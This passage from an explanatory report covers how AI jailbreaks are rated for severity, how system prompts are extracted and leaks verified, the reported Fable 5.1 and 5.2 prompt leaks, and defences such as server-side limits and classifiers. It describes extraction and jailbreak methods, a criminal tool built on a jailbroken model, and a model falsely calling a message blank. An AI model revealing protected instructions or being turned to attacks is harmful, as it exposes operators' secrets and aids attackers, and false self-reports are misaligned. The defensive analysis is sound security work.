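| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help that existing tools also provide | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
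| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | A technique that is already public or very easy to find |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at using language models. A jailbreak scores high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation if it produces work an expert hacker would value but only a highly skilled prompter can operate it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise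 to pick out the few good answers from many bad ones.

If the capability gain is 0, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another.

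*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021, to show how the rating depends on the available tools. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that very many Java programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

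Suppose a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, which would have kept the total down. The assessors could then have raised the level, because a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so, even if the technique is narrow.

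Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the assessment stops. The jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try. The model has done the same thing as in the 2021 case, but attackers no longer learn anything new from it.

The example is simple because it compares a time when nothing could find the flaw with a time when everything can. Real cases will often fall in between. If one expensive tool can find a flaw, or a rival model finds it in one attempt out of ten, assessors would have to decide whether that ability counts as widely available. They would also have to date every rating, since a jailbreak that is serious in June might be trivial by December.

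Amazon's technique shows how much can depend on such decisions. If Anthropic's tests are right, it would score 0 or close to 0 for capability gain. A score of 0 would make it CJS-0. With a score of 1, the other axes would also count, and the technique might score high on those because it needed no elaborate prompting and news reports soon described it. One extra point for capability gain could change the total by more than one point.

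### Who judges capability gain?

The rule against lowering a level should stop a developer from calculating an embarrassing result and then justifying a lower one. But a developer that wants a low rating can still give low scores from the start, and a 0 for capability gain is enough to produce one. Anthropic's draft does not assign the scoring to an independent body.

The developer has the best access to the model and its logs, and also the most to lose from a high rating. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and his co-authors report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

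Being an outsider isn't enough for a government to solve the problem. In June, the US government acted on a finding without giving Anthropic the details in writing, and the company needed about two weeks to complete and discuss its comparison with other models. A government testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the comparison itself if it had the researchers' original prompts and an agreed list of models and tools to compare against.

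Resilient Cyber recommends handing the scale to an established standards group and suggests OWASP, which is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. That system covers many kinds of AI weakness besides jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and admits to being biased. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic and several other AI companies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce those companies' influence but not remove it.

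### What the scale leaves out

The scale covers only cybersecurity. Grading Pliny's claims about chemistry and explosives would require a different scale, and the same axes might not work. In biology, for example, a single answer might matter more than the number of tasks a technique unlocks.

It also doesn't account for where a model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak would be far more dangerous in the agent but would get the same rating. Security teams have had this problem with CVSS, whose base scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used to base federal patching deadlines on CVSS scores but now uses a decision method that accounts for more of the context.

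Adding up the axis scores can also hide differences between jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, even though the first gives experts severe new capabilities and the second is mild in every respect. Assessors can correct this by raising the level of the first, but the result then depends on their judgement again.

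Scoring discoverability may give researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A technique scores 0 on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public. That is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but if a developer ignores a researcher's report, the researcher could raise the technique's severity rating by publishing it.

An older scoring system handles other companies' models quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, gives a score from 0 to 10:

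score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms measure how well the technique carries over to other subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every vendor and every model therefore gets 10 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 4 points from BV and BM, regardless of what it produces.

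0DIN rates a jailbreak as more serious if it also works on other companies' models, while Anthropic rates it as less serious if other models can already provide the same help. Both approaches are defensible. 0DIN's score helps decide how many companies need to be told about a technique, and Anthropic's is better for judging whether one company's model has made attackers more dangerous.

Anthropic's approach has a troubling side effect, however. If assessors count what attackers can cheaply get from another company's model as an existing tool, one company's poor safeguards will lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company. Each rating could be accurate for its own jailbreak while the overall danger kept growing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping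 with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

### What has happened since

In FAR.AI's independent test, the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions in which the other two models failed. This result is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and with the later tests of Fable 5.1. It doesn't rule out a jailbreak that takes more resources to find, or one that someone has found but not disclosed.

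In July, the security company Cato Networks described a Russian-speaking criminal, known as Trim, who was marketing a tool that scans websites for weaknesses. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the tool used a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8, another company's model and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim said that one of the tool's prompts was derived from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt.

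This is evidence that a criminal was trying to make money from a jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Much of the description comes from Trim's own advertising, and Mascellino reports no victims. The conventional programs could do part of the work without AI. The case is also not evidence against Fable 5's classifiers, since the tool used Opus 4.8. Evidence that the jailbreak worked would not show that the leaked prompt helped.

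The severity scale has gained support but is not yet an agreed standard. Anthropic reported that it had found no jailbreak in Fable 5.1 at the scale's top level, "critical". In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a separate rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the forum's system to CVSS. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's first three axes. A shared system would help companies compare findings, but the forum's members would still be proposing the rules for grading their own models.

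## How system prompts are extracted and how a leak is checked

Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 came with an alleged copy of the model's system prompt, and Pliny has since published similar files for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It is often easy to get a model to describe its instructions, but harder to show that the description is accurate, because a model can make up a convincing system prompt.

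### Why a model can reveal its instructions

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, so the text is in the context of every conversation. People often ask models to quote, summarise or reword other text in the context, such as an attached report. Answering a request for the system prompt takes the same abilities.

The model that talks to the user has to read the system prompt, so a chatbot can't hide its instructions from that model the way ordinary software can hide a password from its public-facing part. The markers between the system prompt and the user's messages don't hide anything either. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes them as conventions, with no separation built into the model's architecture.

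*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) attributes models' vulnerability to extraction mainly to training that teaches them to follow users' instructions precisely. The paper adds that developers may not have trained every model on hostile requests, so a model can struggle to tell an innocent question from an extraction attempt.

An operator can add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to keep it confidential. As with the other instructions there, the model usually follows it, but not always. Suppose a model fails to follow it in 2% of attempts. By the formula used earlier for jailbreaks, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one disclosure, and the attacker needs only one because they can keep the copy.

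To test how well models obey an order to keep text secret, Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. Of 363 models, 296 (82%) revealed it at least once.

The other 18% did not necessarily withhold the secret code, since Serpa and colleagues list 50 of those models as still pending and discarded the remaining 17. The 82% figure is also not the chance that a popular assistant will leak its instructions. The models came from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and include cheap and niche ones that rarely appear in security tests. A short code is also much easier to reproduce than a whole system prompt.

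A model can reveal information about its instructions without quoting them, because they are meant to change its answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models had a secret number in their context. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but decoders that estimate it from a model's other output still detected leakage.

### What each route needs and how much it recovers

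The most direct way to extract a system prompt is to get the model to repeat or paraphrase it, which requires only a chat window. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the texts they obtained from 41 models by quality. Only xAI's Grok gave the actual wording. Another 29% of the models gave a detailed account with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than an identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A detailed paraphrase may be enough to show what a rule covers, but it can't settle a dispute about the exact wording.

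Other methods infer the system prompt from many ordinary answers. If a bakery's chatbot recommends rye bread to almost everyone, whatever they ask for, it probably has an instruction to do so. The observer needs no special access, but does need enough answers to see a pattern. These methods miss instructions that don't affect any of those answers, such as a rule about complaints when nobody has complained.

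Zheng and colleagues compared an inference method of this kind with three methods that question the model about its instructions. They tested the methods on four models, using a system prompt they already knew, and scored how closely the results matched it in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The inference method scored between 0.36 and 0.67, and the others between 0.45 and 0.95.

A model's answer can reveal text that the model doesn't acknowledge. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an excitable article on a Chinese news site, gives a small example involving Fable 5.2. It reports that Pliny hid a remark about liking turtles in a message to Claude, which twice replied that the message was blank. When asked to guess an animal that Pliny liked, Claude answered "turtle".

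A model's output probabilities contain more information than its answers. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and the system prompt can shift many of these probabilities. The answer shows only which token the model chose. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) mentions work by Morris and colleagues, who trained a model to recover prompts from such probabilities. This method requires an interface that returns the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not. The recovered prompt is a reconstruction, so some of its words may be wrong.

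The surrounding software can also expose the system prompt. Some coding assistants run partly on the user's computer, and the files the user installs may contain their instructions. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can recover their system prompts from the published code. People have recovered instructions from Anthropic's Claude Code by decompiling the program, which means turning it back into readable code. The wording found in the files should be exact, because the model isn't involved and can't refuse or misquote. The files won't include any text that the company keeps on its servers, which can be the whole system prompt.

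### Scoring a recovered prompt by hand

Researchers who know the real system prompt can measure how much of it an attempt recovered. Take this invented one, which has 20 words in four sentences:

"You are Crumb, the assistant of Hill Bakery. Answer politely. Recommend the rye bread first. Never promise a delivery date."

Zhang and colleagues use two measures of word overlap. An exact match requires every sentence of the original to appear word for word in the recovered text. The other measure allows small differences:

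overlap = L / N

N is the number of words in the original. L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence). The study counts tokens instead of words. An overlap of at least 90% counts as an approximate match.

Similarity of meaning needs a different method. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the usual score is the cosine similarity:

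similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot again means multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results. |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful if this score is at least 0.9.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. To keep the calculation simple enough to do by hand, suppose an embedding has only three, which measure how much a text is about the bakery's products, about delivery and about manners. The original's embedding is (2, 2, 1).

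Suppose that three extraction attempts produce different texts. The first is correct but omits the prompt's last sentence, "Never promise delivery dates." The second is a paraphrase: "I help customers of Hill Bakery, suggest rye bread before other products and avoid promising delivery dates." The third is correct except that its last sentence reads "Always promise a delivery date."

| Recovered text | Exact match? | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
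|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct | No | 18/20 = 90% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | No | 6/20 = 30% | 0.94 |
| "Never" replaced by "Always" | No | 19/20 = 95% | 1.00 |

The paraphrase shares only "of", "Hill", "Bakery", "rye", "bread" and "delivery" with the original, in that order, so it fails badly on word overlap. It leaves out manners, so its numbers are (2, 2, 0). Its similarity to the original is 8 / (3 × 2.83) ≈ 0.94, which is above the 0.9 threshold, so it counts as a success.

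The last text scores at least as well as the others on both percentages, even though it would have the bakery promise what the owner wanted to avoid. With a real embedding, changing "never" to "always" might lower the score, but one word in a long system prompt may barely affect it, so anyone relying on a particular rule has to check that rule.

Added words also don't lower the word-overlap score. If a recovered text contained all 20 words of the original prompt and 100 invented ones, it would still score 100%, because the formula divides by the length of the original. Dividing by the length of the recovered text instead would give 17%.

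### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

An outsider usually doesn't have the original prompt, but can compare the results of several extraction attempts. The text should stay much the same if the model is reading it from its context, and will often change if the model is making it up. In the bakery example, the nearly correct text and the one with "Always" agree on the first three sentences but contradict each other in the last, so an outsider could reasonably trust the first three and ask again about delivery.

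Zhang and colleagues automated this comparison. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extracted texts to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on the other attempts to extract the same prompt. Of the guesses with at least 90% confidence, more than 90% were correct on every set of prompts for all the models shown except Alpaca-7B. For that small early model, about 80% were correct.

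Repeated attempts can agree and still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Just Ask* reports success on all 41 models, but it counts an extraction as successful when the attempts agree with each other to a set degree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures agreement, not accuracy, for models without a public system prompt. Agreement and accuracy were closely correlated (0.94) in tests where the researchers knew the answer, which gives them some reason to trust the score. But 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the researchers asked. They attribute these errors to training data that contained other models' output.

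Some of the 41 models may not have had a system prompt to extract. The team reached them through OpenRouter, which uses the companies' programming interfaces, and Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' system prompt do not apply to its programming interface. A model without a system prompt can still describe how it was trained to behave, and may do so consistently. That would explain why so many of the results were generic.

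Zheng and colleagues also argue that the recovered texts are genuine because they have the expected structure, with priorities and sections of constraints. This is weak evidence, since a model inventing a system prompt would probably use the same structure.

Comparing the extracted text with a published version is a stronger check. The text that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt xAI released. Their text for one part of Claude Code scored 0.94 against the decompiled version. Even with scores this high, individual rules can be wrong, as the bakery example shows.

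Even an official text can be out of date. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared their extraction from Claude 3 Sonnet with a version that an Anthropic employee had posted nine days earlier. The extraction lacked three sentences and had one extra. Several separate extractions had the same differences, and the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the system prompt in the meantime.

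Anyone can also check a system prompt against the model's behaviour. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, did this with the prompt Anthropic had published for Fable 5.1. The prompt contains an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, Fable 5.1 made the same offer in almost the same words. A match on such an odd detail is good evidence that the model had the example in its context. A rule such as "be polite" would be useless for this test, because the model would probably be polite anyway.

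The system prompt's owner can test for a leak more reliably by planting a random string in the prompt, as Serpa and colleagues did. With 16 characters, each one of 62 letters and digits, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible strings, so a model that outputs the right one almost certainly got it from the prompt. A match shows that the string leaked, but not that the rest of the model's answer is accurate.

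### How often extraction succeeds

Zhang and colleagues were among the first to measure prompt extraction systematically. They tested 11 models with prompts from three sources: instructions written by a language model, opening messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, and a collection of role descriptions for chatbots. For each prompt, they made as many as 105 attempts and then had to commit to a single guess. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

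On average across the three sources, the guess approximately matched 68% to 95% of prompts and exactly matched 43% to 74%, depending on the model. For GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, it approximately matched 86% and exactly matched 63%.

These rates are for easy conditions, with short prompts and no instruction to keep them secret. Many of the prompts were requests that people had typed into ChatGPT rather than system prompts in the usual sense. The study therefore shows that models readily repeated text placed before the conversation, but it does not measure how often an attacker would recover a long system prompt from a protected product.

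Das and colleagues later tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and recovered between 29% and 99% of unprotected system prompts, depending on the model, the prompts and the method. From GPT-4.1, they recovered 63% to 80% of the long prompts and 29% to 68% of the short ones, which contradicts their conclusion that short prompts are easier to recover for every model they studied.

More recent results depend heavily on what counts as a leak. In a controlled test on four frontier models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Zheng and colleagues recovered texts with an average similarity of 0.72 to the real, unprotected system prompt. The highest average for any model was 0.79. None of these averages reaches the 0.9 that Das and colleagues require, although scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable. A score of 0.72 is also hard to judge without knowing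 how two unrelated system prompts would score, since most system prompts contain similar material.

Current models can be good at refusing obvious requests for a secret and still reveal it to a persistent attacker. In results from 2026, eight models refused every direct request for a secret number, but they faced only five simple requests for each number. When 363 models faced an attacker who could adapt, 296 revealed a secret code.

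More capable models are not consistently easier or harder targets. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found a weak tendency for models with higher scores on a general knowledge test to leak more, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between models. They suggested that more capable models are also better at following an attacker's instructions. In the 2026 tests by Zheng and colleagues, models that companies offer only as a service resisted extraction for 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for versions that hobbyists and small groups had adapted. Training to resist extraction may now outweigh the earlier tendency, but the two studies used different models and methods.

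### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, The Verge published what its headline called Microsoft's secret rules for its Bing chatbot, and explained why the chatbot called itself Sydney. A Twitter user also claimed to have discovered the chatbot's system prompt.

Zhang and colleagues later extracted the system prompt themselves, even though it instructed the model to refuse to discuss "its prompts, instructions or rules". A plain request had failed, probably because Microsoft used a filter that blocked exact copies of the prompt. The filter apparently missed the same content in a different form.

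Their result makes it very likely that the chatbot had instructions of this kind, but is weaker evidence for the precise wording. Zhang and colleagues thought they had recovered the text almost exactly, but the only official system prompt they had for comparison was Claude 3's, so for Bing they had to rely on agreement between extractions.

### The reported system prompts of Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Pliny posted an alleged system prompt within hours. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) put its length at over 275,000 characters, including descriptions of 46 tools. The version Anthropic published had about 27,000 characters.

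Pliny had published instructions that the model could read, which is prompt extraction and not a breach of Anthropic's systems. Despite the headline that a hacker had cracked the model, there was no public evidence that anyone had broken into Anthropic's servers or taken model weights or customers' data, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, an article by the security vendor Penligent.

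The best-confirmed parts of the file are those that overlap with Anthropic's published version. For example, the file reportedly forbids drawing Sonic and allows reproducing works from before 1929, and Willison quotes both rules from the published text. However, anyone could have copied that text into the file, so the match does not show that the rest is authentic.

Anthropic confirms in its documentation that some chats use unpublished versions of its core system prompt. It publishes only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found further signs of unpublished instructions when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt doesn't mention. The model's reply included rules for the tool and described separate blocks about tools, memory and search that follow the core prompt. Willison had earlier asked Claude for its tool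 descriptions, which Anthropic's published prompts also omit, and it listed them. A model's account of its own context can be wrong, but Fable 5.1's fits both Anthropic's documentation and the contents of Pliny's file.

Confirming the wording of the unpublished nine-tenths is harder. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a copy from a different online collection. That copy's rule against words such as "honestly" is identical to the published one, and the copy also contains rules on memory and web search. If the collection's owner extracted the text independently, a close match with Pliny's file would be strong evidence for both. But one collection may have copied from the other, and then they would count as a single source. Breunig compares the text with Fable 5's system prompt, not with Pliny's file, so his article doesn't show whether the two copies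 match.

Two leaked copies might also differ even if both are genuine, because Anthropic's system assembles the system prompt from blocks that depend on which features are switched on. A user with web search and memory on would have a longer prompt than one without them. To compare leaks fairly, people would have to record the date, product and settings for each.

In November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Pliny had published a 953,659-character system prompt for Fable 5.2, about 30 times as long as Anthropic's 31,881-character version. The article presented the difference as hidden core content. But by its own breakdown, descriptions of 128 tools took up about 330,000 characters, and manuals for 44 tasks, such as filing expenses, took up another 428,000. Only about 196,000 characters dealt with behaviour, memory and safety. If all of Anthropic's text belongs to that last group, Anthropic had released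 about 16% of the group, compared with 3% of the whole prompt.

The two texts may come from different products. The article reports that Pliny obtained the file by breaking into Claude Code, whereas Anthropic's published system prompts are for the Claude apps. Willison had noted in September that the company publishes none for Claude Code. The file may also be too long to have come from a single answer. At roughly four characters per token, it would be about 240,000 tokens, while Penligent gives a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer for Fable 5.1. Unless Fable 5.2 has a much higher limit, somebody must have assembled the file from several answers or taken at least part of it from the software. Each piece could be genuine even if no single conversation contained them all.

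## What a leaked system prompt gives an attacker, and how to limit the damage

The damage from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it, which could be only a request for cheerful answers or could include a working password. OWASP argues in its entry on system prompt leakage that the real risk comes from secrets stored in the prompt and rules that only the model enforces, rather than from disclosure of the wording. It therefore advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It adds that hiding the exact wording achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and observing its responses.

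OWASP published a new edition of its risk list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the entry on system prompt leaks is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers anything in the context that users are not meant to see, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions. SecureFlag's guide to the new entry says that exposure becomes a security problem when it materially increases what an attacker can do, and advises developers to assume that people can discover the hidden context.

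### What each kind of content gives away

| Content | What an attacker learns | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and persona | Almost nothing of use | No protection needed |
| Business rules and limits | Which rules to test | Enforce them on the server |
| Filter criteria | Which requests the model should refuse, and sometimes the wording of the refusal | Check requests and answers outside the model |
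| Tool descriptions | What the assistant can reach and which inputs it accepts | Give each tool as little access as possible |
| Roles and permissions | Which kind of account is worth taking over | Check permissions in code |
| Credentials | Direct access to another system | Keep them out of the prompt, and replace any that leak |

The most dangerous contents of system prompts are also among the rarest. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application known extraction requests, ten times each. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten answers agreed in meaning and two researchers independently accepted the result. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064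 (89%) leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% depending on the platform.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which mainly interests competitors. Far fewer contained something that would help an attacker break in. About 5.1% described internal workflows, such as how the application calls its tools, and 4.7% exposed private documents. Another 2.9% contained developers' personal details, including some home addresses. About 17 applications (1.6%) exposed access secrets, such as passwords to other services. The developer of one popular travel planner had put a map service's key in the system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

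A further 0.8% of the leaked prompts, about nine, contained a platform's rules for defending its model against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These rules don't give an attacker access to anything by themselves, but they show what the defence is designed to detect.

### A bank assistant with a transfer limit

OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states that customers can transfer at most $5,000 a day, and says that this information lets attackers bypass the limit. That is a little misleading, because a customer could also discover the limit by trying to transfer $6,000. The leak matters only if the model alone enforces the limit, a mistake OWASP warns about elsewhere in the entry.

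Suppose the bank does rely on the model. When a customer asks for a transfer, the model compares the amount with the limit in its prompt. If the amount is within the limit, the model calls a transfer tool, and the bank's server sends whatever amount the call specifies. An attacker who has taken over a customer's account and wants to send $9,000 only has to get the model to misapply this one rule.

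Suppose, with invented rates, that each attempt works 0.5% of the time for an attacker who has not seen the system prompt and 2% of the time for one who has. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39% without the prompt and 87% with it. At these rates, a leak would make a bad design worse, but the bank would have a serious problem even if nothing leaked.

The bank then moves the limit to its server, which allows a transfer only if

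S + x ≤ 5,000

where S is the total that the account has already sent that day and x is the new amount, both in dollars. If the customer has sent $3,200 and the model requests another $2,500, the total would be $5,700, so the server refuses. The server identifies the account from the customer's login and reads S from the bank's own records, so nothing the model writes can change either.

Even if the attacker now persuades the model to make a $9,000 transfer, the transfer will fail, whether or not the prompt has leaked. The system prompt can still mention the limit so that the assistant can explain it to customers. A leak of the limit would reveal only information that the bank could publish on its website.

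The attacker can still send $5,000 a day, and a prompt injection could make the assistant send a permitted amount to the wrong person. The bank needs other controls for these cases, such as asking the customer to confirm each new recipient outside the chat. Enforcement in code also works only for exact rules. A server can add up transfers, but it can't easily check whether an answer amounts to investment advice, so the model or a classifier has to enforce that kind of rule.

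### Is extraction a security risk?

Anthropic does not try to prevent extraction. It wrote that techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks" and noted that it publishes system prompts itself.

Other companies take leaks more seriously. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported to them as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports but did not rate them. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, argue that a leaked prompt is valuable to an attacker because it reveals an agent's tools and defences, which makes the next attack easier to target.

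These positions are partly about different prompts. Anthropic writes the system prompts for its own apps and keeps its most important safeguards outside them. A platform that hosts other developers' applications can't assume that every developer has done the same. Serpa and colleagues write that a leaked prompt need not be harmful in itself and that its value to an attacker lies in the privileged information it contains, a view that fits both situations.

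The remaining disagreement is over whether knowing the rules helps an attacker when the prompt contains no secrets. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect. In its tests, prompt injections against GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted system prompt and 41% to 77% of the time with one, depending on the extraction method.

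The attacks with and without the extracted text also used different wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extracted text. The wording probably mattered a good deal, because the success rate tripled even though the extraction method behind the 41% figure had recovered less than 1% of the original prompts' key terms on average.

Comparing the extracted texts with each other is fairer, since those attacks shared the same wording. The method that recovered the most key terms (31%) also had the highest success rate (77%), which suggests that a better copy helps. But a method that recovered only 10% of the terms reached 71%, so a rough idea of the prompt may be almost as useful. The injections against GPT-4o only made the model print a harmless phrase, which is much easier than getting it to do something dangerous.

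*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found a much smaller benefit from inside knowledge. Attackers who knew the correct names of the user and the model succeeded 4.1% more often, while wrong guesses slightly reduced their success. A system prompt might reveal much more than names, so this result doesn't contradict the larger benefit found in the other experiment. Neither experiment tested whether a leaked prompt helps an attacker get past a separate safety classifier.

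In some reported vulnerabilities, a leak was also one step in a longer attack. Yang and colleagues cite a case involving Windsurf, a coding agent, in which attackers could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a tool and steal configuration files. The leak helped attackers find the weakness, but they could access the files because the tool was poorly protected.

### Why a classifier gives less away than a written rule

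A rule in the system prompt has two weaknesses. Anyone who extracts the prompt can read what the model is supposed to refuse, and the model that applies the rule is the same one the attacker is trying to jailbreak.

A separate classifier reduces both problems. The developer uses the rules to train the classifier and doesn't put them in the conversation's context, so the protected model can't repeat them. An attacker has to send test requests to find out exactly what the classifier blocks, and the operator can log and investigate those requests. Persuading the model to ignore its instructions also doesn't directly affect the classifier's decision.

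The classifier's main advantage is that it adds a second check, which a written rule lacks when only the model applies it. Secrecy matters less. Anthropic has published a long list of the cybersecurity activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, and reading the list does not get a request past them.

Rules in the prompt are still useful, because an operator can add one in minutes and models usually follow them. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that safeguards in the system prompt worked best of the methods tested against one kind of jailbreak, but that models tended to reveal those safeguards under the same attacks. Gemma 3 27B, for example, tended to repeat the system prompt before answering. Where such a leak would matter, the paper recommends protecting the model by changing its internal activations instead of relying on the prompt.

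### Keeping secrets out and checking permissions in code

A model can't reveal a secret that it never receives. The travel planner's model needed routes, but not the key to the map service. It could have given the start and destination to the application's server, which would have added the key before passing the request on. A developer who has already put a key in a prompt should replace the key as well as delete it from the prompt, because attackers may have copies that still work.

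A system prompt can also reveal permission rules. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt states that administrators can change any user's records. An attacker who reads this knows which role to claim, but a false claim in the chat achieves nothing if the server checks the role attached to the login instead of letting the model decide who is an administrator. OWASP also advises developers to use separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and to give each agent only the access it needs.

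These measures take programming time, because every tool needs its own checks and a change in policy may mean changing code as well as a sentence in the prompt. But they keep working after the prompt leaks, and they don't make the assistant's ordinary answers worse.

### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The easiest defence to add is an instruction not to reveal the system prompt. Yang and colleagues found one in about 52% of the leaking applications they examined. Such instructions therefore often fail, but the researchers couldn't calculate how often, because they couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak.

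Zheng and colleagues tested such instructions on four frontier models. A plain instruction reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt by only 6.0% on average, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A detailed instruction that described known kinds of extraction attempts reduced the average similarity by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights with the same kind of exponential formula that Anthropic uses to weight tokens when training its probe. A token with a score of 2 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a token with a score of 1.

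The team then measured how the model divided its attention between the secrecy instruction and the attacker's request:

defence share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

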